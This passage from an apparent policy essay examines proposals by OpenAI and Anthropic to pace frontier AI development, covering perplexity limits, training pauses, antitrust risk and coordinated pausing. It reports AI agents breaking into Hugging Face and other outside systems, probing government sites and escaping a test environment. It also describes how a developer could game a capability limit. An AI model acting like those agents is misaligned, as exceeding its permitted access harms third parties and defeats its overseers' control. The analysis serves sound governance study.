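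Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one text fragment in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give each of those fragments a probability of one in ten billion, each will have a loss of about 23, raising the average loss by a little over 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then score almost as badly as GPT-3.5 and comfortably meet a limit meant to stop it. An auditor would notice this trick but could miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear whether a developer that changes how it splits text into fragments is cheating or just trying a better method.

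Models would still improve a lot even if developers honestly kept to a limit on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% (95% CI*, Ivanov found that capability among downloadable models with the same perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most about halve the speed of progress. It might do less, since companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. They could also keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the limit ended.

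Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable outside body judges compliance, because companies could improve a weak standard later. They would add a limit on new pretraining methods, to stop unused progress from building up. But a company can hide a better method more easily than a data centre, so this limit would be harder to enforce than one on computing power.

Other measures also have problems, because models often reach the top of a test soon after researchers create it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI systems went from about 20 percent success to nearly perfect scores in fifteen months. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. A ceiling set on such a test would stop distinguishing between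 models when it was most needed.

Whether a company has reached a threshold can also depend on the measure used. According to SmarterX, one threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of progress. The slope of OpenAI's loss curve has far more than doubled, but the slope of its models' scores on another test might not have.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly after incidents:

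| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Event just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Paused training | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| By late September | Anthropic | Moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training | Its models broke into outside systems during tests |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its newest models | An agent escaped a test environment |
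| November | Anthropic | Put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Amodei called for a slowdown in September |

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest examples of a leading developer giving something up. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. In September, OpenAI abandoned the training run in which an agent had escaped, and the company planned to start a new one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

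The July pause began before employees published their statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The cause of the September pause is harder to judge. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Amodei had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier and that politicians were pressing companies to slow down. These calls may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause without looking weak. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop and find out why its agents kept breaking into other organisations' systems.

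OpenAI paused even though not all of its rivals did, so the disadvantage of moving first doesn't always prevent restraint. A company may accept that disadvantage for a while when the danger comes from its own systems and it could be blamed for the next break-in. It is less likely to do so when the whole industry creates the danger. OpenAI also kept ChatGPT and its service for other developers running, so it lost research time but could keep earning money.

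Anthropic's changes are better evidence that calls for a slowdown can affect behaviour, because Amodei presented them as part of his plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. If Anthropic was improving at the rate shown by OpenAI's loss curve, six weeks in 2026 brought as much progress as about ten months at the earlier rate. But Anthropic could keep improving its methods during the delay and recover some of the lost time later. Outsiders also can't check the original schedule, though the evaluators inside the company might be able to.

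Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this completely inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Claude needs six more generations to reach dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, during which Anthropic could still use its older models for research. A longer wait would matter more, and Amodei said Anthropic could lengthen it over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

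AI shares had fallen when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the wait and the delay. They had been volatile since the company went public eleven days earlier, so the rise may mean little, but it suggests that investors thought the sacrifice was small. There was no sign of a matching cut in spending on data centres, and a company that delays pretraining can use the same chips for reinforcement learning or for serving customers.

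The clearest case of one company's statement changing what another did was OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of loss figures. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and said he was "responding in kind". Companies rarely share this information, so OpenAI's disclosure probably caused Anthropic's. But a company gives up much less by publishing a loss curve than by stopping a training run, and it can easily see whether a rival has published one too.

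### The competition-law problem

Rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a pact to limit output without considering whether it did any good. A company can be fined $100 million or more, and its executives can face up to ten years in prison. In Europe, the fine can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide sales.

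A safety motive is not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Agreements to hold back can also harm the public. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled.

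Courts are more lenient toward industry safety standards, and usually weigh a standard's benefits against the harm to competition. AI developers could probably therefore legally agree on a common test for dangerous abilities. A ceiling on capability would be legally riskier because it would stop them from improving their products, and an agreement to delay their next models by six months would be riskier still. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

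Companies can reduce the risk in several ways. American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for something, so a request to the US government like "Pacing the Frontier" is much safer than a private pact. Companies can also each adopt a limit independently. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal this way, with laboratories using the measure "individually" to pace themselves. But if executives publicly invite rivals to adopt a limit and the rivals do so, a court might infer an agreement. Companies could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge their plan, though its answer would not stop private lawsuits.

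*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a more formal arrangement. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses some work and tells the others, who pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, or a law. An agreement between developers carries the most obvious legal risk. A shared auditor would reduce the need for rivals to exchange secrets, but they would still be agreeing to pause together. A law would remove most of the risk because each company would be obeying the government, not making a deal with competitors.

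Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and protect the participants from some competition claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A president could try to use it to protect AI companies that agree to slow down, but Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

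### Preparing for an agreement or replacing one

Supporters of these statements can point out that the proposals quickly became more concrete. In July, employees asked for tools without describing them. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published data, proposed ways to measure progress and explained the flaws in those measures. If a serious accident made governments want limits within weeks, they could start from this work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to publish such a proposal.

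The case against these calls is that they let companies look responsible while choosing their own rules. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to Amodei setting the pace and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps companies in roughly the same order can benefit the leader. The Rupture Brief adds that OpenAI's proposal names neither an outside verifier nor a government overseer. If such a proposal convinces legislators that the industry has the problem under control, they may put off writing a law. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program may have encouraged the same delay in its early years.

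Larsen and colleagues considered this danger and thought the benefit of setting any real limit probably outweighed it. That seems right if a limit exists, but by early December the companies had agreed only that they should discuss one. Their requests for legislation are more encouraging, though a company can safely support a law that it doesn't expect to pass. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted alone. Anthropic may be willing to accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too, or it may see little risk in proposing one while Trump can veto any bill. It could show that it is serious by lobbying for a bill that requires the longer wait, especially if it is still ahead of its rivals and would have the most to lose from waiting.
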